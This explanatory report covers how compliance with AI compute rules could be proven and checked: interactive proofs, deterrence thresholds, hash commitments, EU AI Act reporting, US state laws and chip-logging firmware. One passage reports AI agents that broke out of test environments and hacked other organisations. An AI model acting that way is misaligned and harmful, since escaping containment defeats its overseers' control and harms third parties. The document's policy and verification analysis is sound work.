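# The prover in AI compute verification: who must show compliance, and with what evidence

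## Who proves, who checks, and what cheating is assumed

AI compute verification means checking how many AI chips someone owns, which models they trained on them, and what they ran afterwards. Most of it exists only as proposals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a survey of states' options, that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies involved.

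AI chips are processors made for the arithmetic of machine learning, and companies run thousands of them in data centres, mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers inside it, until the model does well on a large body of example data. Inference runs the trained model to answer a user's request. "Compute" usually means the chips and the processing they do, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives a figure of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them running at full speed would need about a year to do that training.

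Rules on AI compute might cap the size of a training run, demand a safety test before release, or require a report. An outsider can check very little of this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, points out that serving customers, training stronger models and safety research all use the same chips. Shavit notes that training runs for useful and criminal purposes also look alike, since they need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. An inspector who counts servers and reads the electricity meter can tell that a data centre is busy but not what it is computing, so someone inside has to supply that information.

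### Prover and verifier

The prover is the party that asserts compliance and must supply evidence for it, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Both terms come from theoretical computer science. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) used them for two machines that exchange messages. In this model the verifier can question the prover, as an audience can question a lecturer, whereas computer scientists had mostly thought of a proof as something one could write down in a book. The prover has unlimited computing power, the verifier has little, and the verifier's questions depend on coin tosses hidden from the prover.

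In one of their examples, the prover claims that some number *x* is not a square in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. In each round the verifier squares a random number and tosses a coin. It sends the square if the coin lands heads, and the square times *x* if it lands tails. The prover must then say how the coin landed. If *x* is not a square, the numbers sent on tails are not squares, and a prover with enough computing power can always tell them from the ones sent on heads. If *x* is a square, both kinds of message look the same and the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes one round with probability 1/2, ten rounds with probability below one in a thousand, and twenty with probability about one in a million.

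Much of this carried over into AI verification. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover, only the randomness of its own coin tosses, and it accepts a small chance of error. Goldwasser and colleagues also measured how much the verifier learns beyond the fact that the claim is true, and for some claims they reduced this to essentially nothing. This was the beginning of the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

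Compute verification uses the word "proof" loosely. A proof may be a report that a company signs and sends to a regulator, a set of training records that an inspector can partly rerun to check the declared result, or a statement about a chip's software that the chip signs with a key in its own hardware. The strictest form is a zero-knowledge proof. But claims about AI compute concern physical events, and even a flawless cryptographic proof covers only the numbers that went into it. If the prover enters records from a different training run, the proof will still be mathematically correct, but it will describe the wrong run.

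Shavit's definition fits this wider use. The prover develops an AI system and wants to show that it is following the rules, and the verifier can ask it to take actions, such as disclosing information about a training run. Baker and colleagues separate two things the prover has to show. Its declared (self-reported) uses of compute must comply with the rules, and there must be no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The second is much harder to show, because the prover has no record it can open to show that undeclared uses don't exist.

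### Who has to do the proving

In Shavit's proposal, the prover is the chip owner, who runs firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) that logs limited information about each chip's activity. Whoever trains a model must also keep a training transcript, which contains a record of the data in order, the settings and code, and copies of the weights saved during training. The chip owner and the trainer may be different companies, since many developers rent their chips.

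Other schemes cover what happens after training. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the prover is an untrusted owner of computing hardware who makes claims about the inference it performed, and the verifier chooses afterwards which claims to check. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) require more of a computing cluster's operator, who must show that no undeclared workload ran on the cluster.

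A state is the hardest prover to check. Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the worst case, in which a government colludes with all its domestic companies. A regulator who doubts a developer can ask the cloud provider that rents out the chips, or the firm that made them, and then try to work out which of them is to blame. If the state is colluding with those firms, none of them is an independent source of evidence. Shavit raises the same worry about a chipmaker that writes the logging firmware and colludes with the prover to leave a way around it.

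Within one country, the verifier has legal authority. Regulators can fine or prosecute companies, and they already require them to keep records that show compliance, as with financial transactions. Between countries, each side agrees to be checked in return for assurance about the other. Shavit's precedent is the START treaties on nuclear arms, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random and gained certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Each party to such a treaty is both prover and verifier, so it must accept the same intrusions it demands of its rival. Because such a verifier has motives of its own, Cankaya assumes that it will try to use inspections to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms, does not address how the United States and China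 would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Honest, covert and openly malicious provers

An honest prover follows the procedure, so the verifier only has to worry about errors. A malicious prover may do anything. Cryptographers long worked with malicious parties and "semi-honest" ones, which follow the protocol but study the messages to learn things they shouldn't. The semi-honest model fits a verifier trying to learn secrets better than it fits a cheating prover. Protection against semi-honest parties is efficient but weak, and the stronger protection against malicious parties is often too inefficient to use.

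Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, define a type of adversary between the semi-honest and the malicious. A covert adversary will cheat if it benefits, but only if it expects to keep looking compliant. They had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where nobody can assume honesty but exposure brings embarrassment and a lost reputation. They assumed that such a party weighs the risk of exposure against the benefit of cheating, so the model has to include a numerical value for that risk.

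That number is the deterrence factor ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a strategy would let the adversary cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties detect the cheating with probability at least ε × *p*. They always detect it at ε = 1, while the definition explicitly allows some cheating to succeed at lower values.

A technique in Aumann and Lindell's protocol shows where such a number comes from. One party must send another an encrypted version of a calculation, and the recipient cannot tell whether it is correct. The recipient therefore asks for several copies, opens all but one of them at random, and uses the unopened one. A sender who doctors a single copy escapes only if that copy is left unopened, so the recipient finds the doctored copy two times in three with three copies, and nine times in ten with ten. (In the full protocol, at the settings Aumann and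 Lindell give, another possible attack lowers the three-copy figure to one half.) Catching the sender with certainty would require far more work than making these few extra copies.

Compute verification adopted the model for the same reason. Shavit uses it by name, and Cankaya explains why covert attackers are easier to defend against. An openly malicious attacker can keep trying every available method, and the defender has to stop every attempt. A covert attacker fails once a single attempt is detected, so checking a random sample may be enough.

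### When cheating stops paying

How large the chance of detection must be depends on the stakes. Set the prover's payoff from compliance at zero. Let *G* be its gain from cheating that goes undetected, *L* its loss if the verifier finds out, and *p* the probability of detection. Suppose also that detection wipes out the gain. A prover that cheats can then expect

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, that is, when *G* < *p*(*G* + *L*), or

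*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so any chance of detection above 10 percent deters cheating. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a state under an arms-control treaty.

Cankaya states the rule more loosely: the likelihood of detection times the cost of getting caught must exceed the "expected gain". If the expected gain means (1 − *p*)*G*, this is the condition above and gives 10 percent again. If it means the whole of *G*, the condition becomes *p* > *G*/*L*, and the same figures give 1/9, or about 11 percent. The difference looks trivial there. It grows quickly as the penalty shrinks:

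| Loss if detected | Threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*) | Threshold *G*/*L* |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 11% |
| 3 times the gain | 25% | 33% |
| equal to the gain | 50% | 100% |
| one third of the gain | 75% | no probability is enough |

The right-hand column applies to a cheater who keeps the gain even after detection. In Avenhaus's model of the Munich transport system, a passenger caught without a ticket pays the fine but still saves the fare, so inspections deter cheating once their frequency exceeds the fare divided by the fine. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a bank robber, who is harder to deter if he may keep the money after being caught. In the strictest of their three definitions, a cheater whom the honest parties detect learns nothing, while in a milder one it keeps what it learned.

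AI training is closer to the case where the robber keeps the money because, as Shavit observes, the owner can copy the weights without leaving a trace once a forbidden training run has finished. Unless the verifier can seize every copy or detect the run before it ends, *G*/*L* is the safer threshold to plan with.

False accusations raise the threshold further because they make compliance less attractive. If a compliant prover is falsely accused with probability α and loses *f* each time, the detection probability in Avenhaus's model must exceed (*G* + α*f*)/(*G* + *L*). With the earlier figures, a 10 percent rate of false accusations and a loss of 3 from each would raise the threshold from 10 to 13 percent. False accusations also weaken the verifier's incentive to inspect, because if everyone complies, inspecting only makes the verifier worse off. Avenhaus's solution is for the verifier to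 commit credibly to an inspection policy announced in advance. A treaty with a fixed inspection regime can provide that commitment.

Gan applies this reasoning to a pause in AI development between two rival powers. In his example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret breakout that its rival fails to answer, and 1.0 from the open race that follows detection. The gain from successful cheating, *G*, is therefore 0.7, the loss from being caught, *L*, is 1.5, and a detection probability of about 32 percent is enough to deter cheating. These payoffs are illustrative, and Gan concedes that no evidence guides the national values behind them. At this threshold, a country that cheats still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Cutting that figure to 10 percent would take about six times the monitoring, more than three times what either country in the example would agree to.

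### Where the assumption fails

This calculation assumes that a cheater loses something when caught. A state that has already decided to leave an agreement, and needs only a few months of secrecy first, loses almost nothing if it is exposed at the end of them. Its *L* is close to zero, so the detection probability needed to deter it, *G*/(*G* + *L*), is close to 1. A very large *G* has the same effect: if a secret lead in AI is worth 99 times the penalty, only a detection probability above 99 percent deters. The checks can still serve as an alarm, but their value then depends on how quickly they detect cheating. In Gan's model, a follower that breaks out twelve months into the pause catches up with the leader after 8.6 months, so detection in the tenth month after breakout is too late to help.

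The verifier also partly determines *L*. Gan includes the condition that the injured country must prefer to restart its own programme after a finding, since otherwise its threat to do so is not credible. *How to Catch a GPU* does not specify a response to detection, as its limitations section acknowledges, so readers cannot tell whether a given probability of detection would deter anyone. *L* is also lower if the prover can pass off a suspicious mismatch as a technical fault.

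The chance of detection, *p*, is also open to doubt. Cankaya points out that an attacker can build a replica of the monitoring system, rehearse on it in secret, and then use only the methods that have worked reliably. The relevant chance is that of detecting those methods, and it may be much lower than a test with careless cheaters would suggest.

A prover might also try to avoid detection by handing over nothing. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define it as a violation. Either rule makes refusal about as bad for the prover as detection. The deterrence condition requires this, because otherwise every covert cheat would decline the inspection.

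### Hash, commitment and challenge

In most technical schemes, the prover commits to its account early and reveals parts of it later. It does this with a hash, a short fingerprint of data for which nobody can feasibly find a second matching input. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3 and has no visible likeness to the first. A file of many gigabytes also produces 64 characters, and nobody can work back from them to the file.

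Suppose that a company keeps 1,000 records of a training run, one for each stretch of the work. On Monday it computes the hash of each record and sends the 1,000 hashes to the verifier. The hashes are its commitment: it has revealed nothing about the run, but it can no longer change a record unnoticed. On Friday the verifier draws a number at random, say 417, and demands that record. This demand is the challenge. The company produces record 417, the verifier hashes it, and the result must equal the string that arrived on Monday. If the company has altered one digit in the meantime the two will differ, and if it has lost the record it fails the challenge as well. (A record with few possible contents, such as a bare yes or no, needs some random characters added before hashing. Otherwise the verifier could hash both answers and see which one fits.)

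The verifier must draw its number after the commitment, by a method the prover cannot predict. Otherwise the prover would prepare record 417 with care and neglect the rest. Because the prover does not know which records the verifier will ask for, it has to keep all of them, and in the design by Cankaya and colleagues it must do so for as long as the agreement requires. The verifier holds only hashes, which it may challenge at any time, and it need not challenge them all.

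A commitment does not make a record true. If the company had invented record 417 on Sunday, the hash would still match on Friday. The verifier therefore needs to compare the record with evidence that does not come from the prover alone. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware copies and hashes the weights in its memory at a random moment, and the prover must later produce weights that match the hash and a training history that would have led to them. In Cankaya and colleagues' scheme, devices on the data centre's cables hash the traffic as it passes.

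### How many challenges are enough

Let *q* be the fraction of records that are false, and let the verifier challenge *k* of them at random. Each challenge misses the false ones with probability 1 − *q*, all *k* of them miss with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, and the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

The coin-toss proof of 1985 follows the same formula with *q* = 1/2. In Cankaya and colleagues' worked example, 3,200 challenges have about a 96 percent probability of detecting misreporting when 0.1 percent of the records are false. A data centre that produces ten billion records needs no more challenges than one that produces ten million, as long as the false share is the same, which makes sampling practical at scale. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect uses the same reasoning.

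Deterrence can take even fewer challenges. At the same 0.1 percent, 106 challenges give a detection probability above 10 percent, which is enough to deter the prover with *G* = 1 and *L* = 9. Reaching the 32 percent in Gan's example takes 383 challenges.

Detection is much less likely when only a few records are false. If 0.01 percent of the records are false, 3,200 challenges have a 27 percent chance of finding one. If one record in ten million is false, the chance is about 0.03 percent. The two parties therefore have to agree on how much cheating would matter before they choose *k*, and Cankaya lists that among his open questions. The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it opens. If it recognises only half of them, *q* is in effect halved, and the 96 percent chance of detection falls to 80 percent. Challenges also cannot detect work that the prover never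 recorded, however many the verifier makes.

To judge any scheme of this kind, one has to ask:

- Who makes the claim? A developer, a cloud provider and a state have different secrets to protect and different accomplices to call on.
- How does the scheme assume that this party will cheat, and what would it lose by detection?
- What must it record, for how long, and how much of that does it hand over?
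- Which part of the evidence does it not control?
- What could still be false after the prover has passed every check?

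## What current law makes developers report

Under current law, the prover is the company that develops an AI model, the verifier is a public authority, and most of the evidence is the company's own paperwork. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on compute. It presumes that a model is risky if its training exceeds a fixed number of operations, and it requires the developer to estimate and report how many operations the training used. The American state laws mainly cover safety plans and incidents.

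The EU duties apply to "providers", the companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers.

### The presumption and the notification

*Article 51* of the act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, puts a model in a stricter class, models "with systemic risk", if it has "high-impact capabilities". The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach that total in about 23 days. The Commission can amend the threshold. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), it had not committed to doing so in April 2026,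 although the figure dated from 2023 and tens of models were about to exceed it.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise providers to estimate total training compute before a large run starts, since companies allocate chips long in advance, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate meets the threshold. The notification should give the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider arrived at it. The guidelines do not call for logs or invoices at this stage.

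A provider may argue in its notification that the model is less capable than the presumption implies. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission expects it to support the argument with actual or forecast benchmark results. Safety measures do not count toward this argument, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission decides.

A provider that estimates its compute at below 10²⁵ reports nothing and only has to keep monitoring its compute use in case the total later exceeds that threshold. The Commission therefore receives documents only from providers that admit to being over the threshold, and it is not notified when a provider wrongly concludes that it is under. If the Commission discovers the error, it can classify the model itself and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

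### Counting to 10²⁵

The guidelines describe two ways of estimating training compute. The first starts from the model's design. For a large "dense" language model, in which every parameter (weight) helps to process every token (a word or fragment of a word), the total is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

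Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

nearly four times the EU threshold. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite the same total from Meta's own report on the model, along with the number of chips, 16,384 H100s.

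The second method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time they ran in seconds, *H* their peak speed and *U* the share of that speed they achieved on average. In its own examples the Commission takes 989 × 10¹² operations a second as the H100's peak and assumes 50 percent utilisation. On those figures Meta's chips would have needed about 54 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent they would have needed 68.

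The two methods can give very different totals. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100 hours. The hardware method puts its training compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the first formula, a model of this size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's list. Either the chips ran far below 50 percent utilization or they did work that the formula leaves out. The example gives no token count, so a reader cannot tell which.

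Under the guidelines, the provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training text written by another model). This includes data that is later discarded, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, adding a fifth to the total above. If the developer kept only one trillion of those tokens, the other nine trillion would leave no trace in the finished model.

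The total excludes compute spent on safety tests, on experiments whose results the company discarded, and on training auxiliary models or any larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. An outsider who saw only that the chips were busy could not tell which work counts toward the total, because that often depends on what the developer did with the result.

Providers may choose any method that, in their best judgement, comes within 30 percent of the reported figure. A reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore stand for anything between 2.7 and 4.9 × 10²⁵, so the second significant figure adds little information. The margin matters more near the threshold, where a provider that has used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could estimate 9.5 × 10²⁴ in good faith and have no reason to notify anyone.

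The inputs to the two formulas differ in how far someone other than the developer could check them:

| Input | Evidence from outside the developer |
|---|---|
| Parameters, *P* | Anyone who has the weights can count them |
| Training tokens, *D* | None in the weights; the count is in the developer's data records |
| Chips and running time, *N* and *L* | The cloud provider's records, if the developer rented the chips |
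| Peak speed, *H* | The chipmaker's data sheet, once the number format is known |
| Utilisation, *U* | Little; the developer measures it |

The number format matters because an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and the guidelines count every operation equally, regardless of precision.

### The file behind the number

Providers of general-purpose models, whether above or below the threshold, must also keep technical documentation under Article 53 and show it to the authorities on request. The main exemption is for certain open-source models without systemic risk. Annex XI of the act (Future of Life Institute copy) lists the required contents, which include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The guidelines add that providers should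 document the assumptions and uncertainties behind their compute estimates.

Energy use could provide a check on declared compute, since the electricity company keeps its own meter readings. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 16,384 of them running at that power for 54 days would use about 15 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and the rest of the building. A developer that declared a quarter of the compute would have trouble explaining that electricity bill. But the annex allows a provider that does not know its energy consumption to base the figure on the computational resources used, and an energy figure produced that way can't independently confirm the declared compute.

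### What the Commission can demand

The duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order corrective measures or withdrawal from the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101).

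The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what an evaluation may involve. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission, or independent experts it appoints, may obtain access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and this access may match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the provider cannot learn from its logs which tests it faces.

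All the examples in that list concern the model as it exists now. Evaluators with the weights can count *P* and measure what the model can do, but they cannot recover *D*. The regulation does not name training logs or the training cluster. The list is open-ended, so a decision might still cover them. The Commission can also request the logs as documents under Article 91, in which case it would receive the provider's copy.

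Physical inspection has a narrower legal basis. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm note, places staff interviews and visits to premises under Article 75a. That article concerns AI systems that only the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. The note mentions no right to interview staff or visit premises to check a model's training compute.

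The Office is also small for the job. Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, said the Office would gain 38 more people in all. It will probably look harder at companies that have not adopted the EU's voluntary code of practice. The guidelines say that companies which adopt the code can expect supervision to focus on whether they keep to it, while others may receive more requests for information and model access. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), but Meta did not.

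### What it has used so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's note to 29 August. They were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but Mondaq's note treats the requests to model providers as legally binding, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that ignores one or gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

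One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The note does not list training compute among the subjects.

The cases that may come next are not about compute either. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the EU to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The proceedings would concern incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves.

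The Commission can also hear from people whom the developer does not control. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower tool for engineers, contractors and compliance staff, and a complaints channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Engineers are the better source on compute because someone on the training team may know that the documented token count is wrong, while a business customer sees only the model's answers and some documentation.

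### Does the fine deter?

A company with products to sell and a reputation to lose resembles the covert adversary. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If hiding a model's true compute saved it €30 million in compliance costs, and it kept the savings after being caught, the chance of detection needed to deter it would be 10 percent under the *G*/*L* rule. If the deception also brought the model to market months earlier, a head start worth €300 million, the fine alone would not deter the company even if detection were certain.

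Withdrawal from the market could cost far more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He also said that an order to stop using a system until it complied could hurt more than a one-time penalty. For a company that earns much of its revenue in the EU, *L* then includes months of lost sales.

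### The American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. By the estimate above, Llama 3.1 405B is well over the EU threshold but well under California's. The operation count only determines which developers the law covers, and they do not have to report it.

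California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Outsiders can check whether a developer has published the required documents and test a released model against them, but SB 53 requires no independent audit, so they have to take the company's word that staff follow the framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, such as a missing report or a materially false statement. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is roughly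 300 times as high.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and they too apply both to failing to report and to making false statements.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. How much an audit can establish about compute depends on which records the auditor examines. Comparing a developer's safety procedures with its published policy reveals nothing about FLOP, but an auditor who can see the cloud provider's bills can calculate *N* × *L* without relying on the developer's estimate.

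Outside auditors also appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, so it creates no penalty for a company that reports falsely or not at all.

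### How far enforcement rests on self-reporting

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that enforcement of compute thresholds "rests on self-reporting" because nobody has a technical means of checking a training run. They are right about the compute figure itself. In the EU, the developer chooses the estimation method, supplies the inputs, decides which work counts and judges its own margin of error. The seemingly independent estimate for Llama 3.1 405B also uses a token count that Meta published.

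The claim goes too far as a description of the whole law. The Commission can classify a model as one with systemic risk because of its capabilities, regardless of what its provider reports about FLOP. It can also test those capabilities itself and punish false answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are concerned with technical verification, but self-reports can also be enforced in other ways. Tax authorities start from what people declare about themselves, and they get a good deal of compliance through penalties, informants and other people's records.

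These powers work better against large understatements of training compute than small ones. To bring Llama 3.1 405B below the threshold, Meta would have had to claim at most 4.1 trillion training tokens and hide the other 11.5 trillion. An evaluator could count the 405 billion parameters, see that the model performed far better than so little training would suggest, and ask for the data records. If a provider had used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declared 9.5 × 10²⁴, an evaluator would see almost no sign of the difference. Such small understatements matter less than they did in 2023, because a model so close to the threshold is no longer among the most advanced.

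Undeclared training is the larger gap. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, treats verifying undeclared runs as a problem alongside verifying declared ones. The AI Act hardly covers undeclared runs, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, use it only for in-house research with no plan to sell it, and not have to notify the Commission.

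## What chip owners must record and hand over

Under Shavit's 2023 proposal, chip owners would have to run logging firmware, keep training transcripts, and let inspectors examine randomly chosen chips. The chips would record even the in-house research runs that go unreported under the AI Act. The proposal was the first detailed design to treat the party proving compliance with AI training rules as a covert adversary.

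Shavit considers two settings, one in which a company must show compliance to its own government and one in which a state must show it to other states. The records are the same in both, but a state can cheat in more ways. It may employ professional hackers, tamper with hardware before it reaches the data centre, or order several companies to pool their chips. Shavit models the second setting on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, depending on how long they run and how they are configured, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks how countries use them.

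The scheme could support many kinds of rules. The verifier could check a run's total FLOP, whether the training text contained code for breaking into computers, and what share of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. The verifier could also test the finished model on a benchmark. The records would include the number of training tokens, which an EU evaluator cannot recover from the weights.

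### What the chip records

A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so the trainer splits them into shards and puts one on each chip. If 128 chips shared a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each would hold about 3.2 billion weights. Every training step updates the shards, so a chip's memory always contains an up-to-date result of the run.

A weight snapshot is a copy of that shard. The firmware freezes the chip at a random moment, so that the owner cannot prepare for it, then copies the shard to the ordinary processor attached to the chip and computes a hash. The owner keeps the copy in its own storage. The hash is stored where the owner cannot alter it, either in memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to or on a server that the verifier trusts. On-chip storage suits data centres with no outside connection. If the hash goes to a server, the chip stays frozen until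 the server acknowledges receipt.

One shard of a model's weights is enough to identify the training run that produced it. Even with every weight rounded to a single bit, a shard of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible values, and the run's data, settings and random seed determine almost exactly which one appears. Shavit argues that it would plausibly be very hard to find a different, legitimate-looking run that produces the same shard, though nobody has proved this.

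In Shavit's examples, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. The chips in a training run work in step, so the others may have to wait while one is frozen for a snapshot. With 16,384 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, one of them would take a snapshot about every 53 seconds. If each snapshot stopped the whole run for a second, training would take about 2 percent longer. Shavit remarks that owners would accept a total overhead of 1 percent far more easily than one of 20 percent.

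The firmware also needs the location of the weights in memory, since every program arranges memory differently. It could log the regions that the owner says contain weights, along with the program running on the chip, so that the verifier can check the owner's claim later. Under a stricter option, a server trusted by the verifier would approve each program before it runs, much as Apple approves iPhone apps.

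### What the owner keeps

A snapshot alone would be useless to the verifier, who does not know the other shards or even how many there are. The owner therefore has to keep a training transcript as well, or get it from the developer who rented the chips. It contains:

- the settings, which include the training code, the random seed, and the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce);
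- the training data, batch by batch, in the order in which the model saw it;
- checkpoints from regular intervals during the run, together with the state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

With these records, someone who has similar chips can start from one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training, and get close to the following checkpoint. Small variations in the hardware's arithmetic prevent an exact match.

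The owner has to store the checkpoints until the verifier has finished with them, and they take up a lot of space. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A common type of optimiser also keeps two running averages for each weight, which add another 3.2 terabytes at four bytes each. A hundred checkpoints containing both the weights and the averages would fill about 400 terabytes.

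Owners must keep transcripts of small runs too. They cannot predict which chips the verifier will choose, and without its transcript, a shard from a small experiment looks like a shard from a forbidden run. Shavit lists finding less burdensome ways to show that a chip took part only in a short run as a problem for future research.

At the start of a run, the developer must also generate the initial weights with a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can later confirm where the run began. Shavit suggests that the developer also hash its settings and data before training, and that the firmware log this hash. This commits the developer to an account of the data before it knows what the weights will become or when snapshots will be taken, so it cannot later change that account to fit them.

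| Record | Who produces it | Who keeps it | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshot | The chip's firmware | The owner | Nothing directly; a trusted cluster reads it |
| Hash of the snapshot | The chip's firmware | The chip, or the verifier's server | The hash |
| Training transcript | The developer | The owner or developer | Hashes; a trusted cluster reads selected parts |
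| Entry in the chip directory | Chipmakers and governments | An international body | The chip's serial number and owner |

The chip owner stores nearly all of the evidence but does not control when the snapshots happen, which hash the firmware computes, or which chips the verifier picks.

### How an inspection works

The owner periodically reports the hashes its chips have logged, along with hashes of the transcript that explains each one. The verifier then picks chips at random from the directory, which an international consortium would compile by tracking every new chip from the factory to its buyer.

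An inspector visits the data centre, or the owner sends the chips to a neutral site. Most of these chips sit in servers that staff can easily remove, and the owner can take out the storage first to protect secrets. The inspector checks the serial number against the directory, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip, then reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of physical tampering.

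Signed reports sent over a network might deter most owners, but a determined state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections. Shavit relies on later inspections to catch this, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, and a tampered chip is as incriminating as one with a forbidden snapshot.

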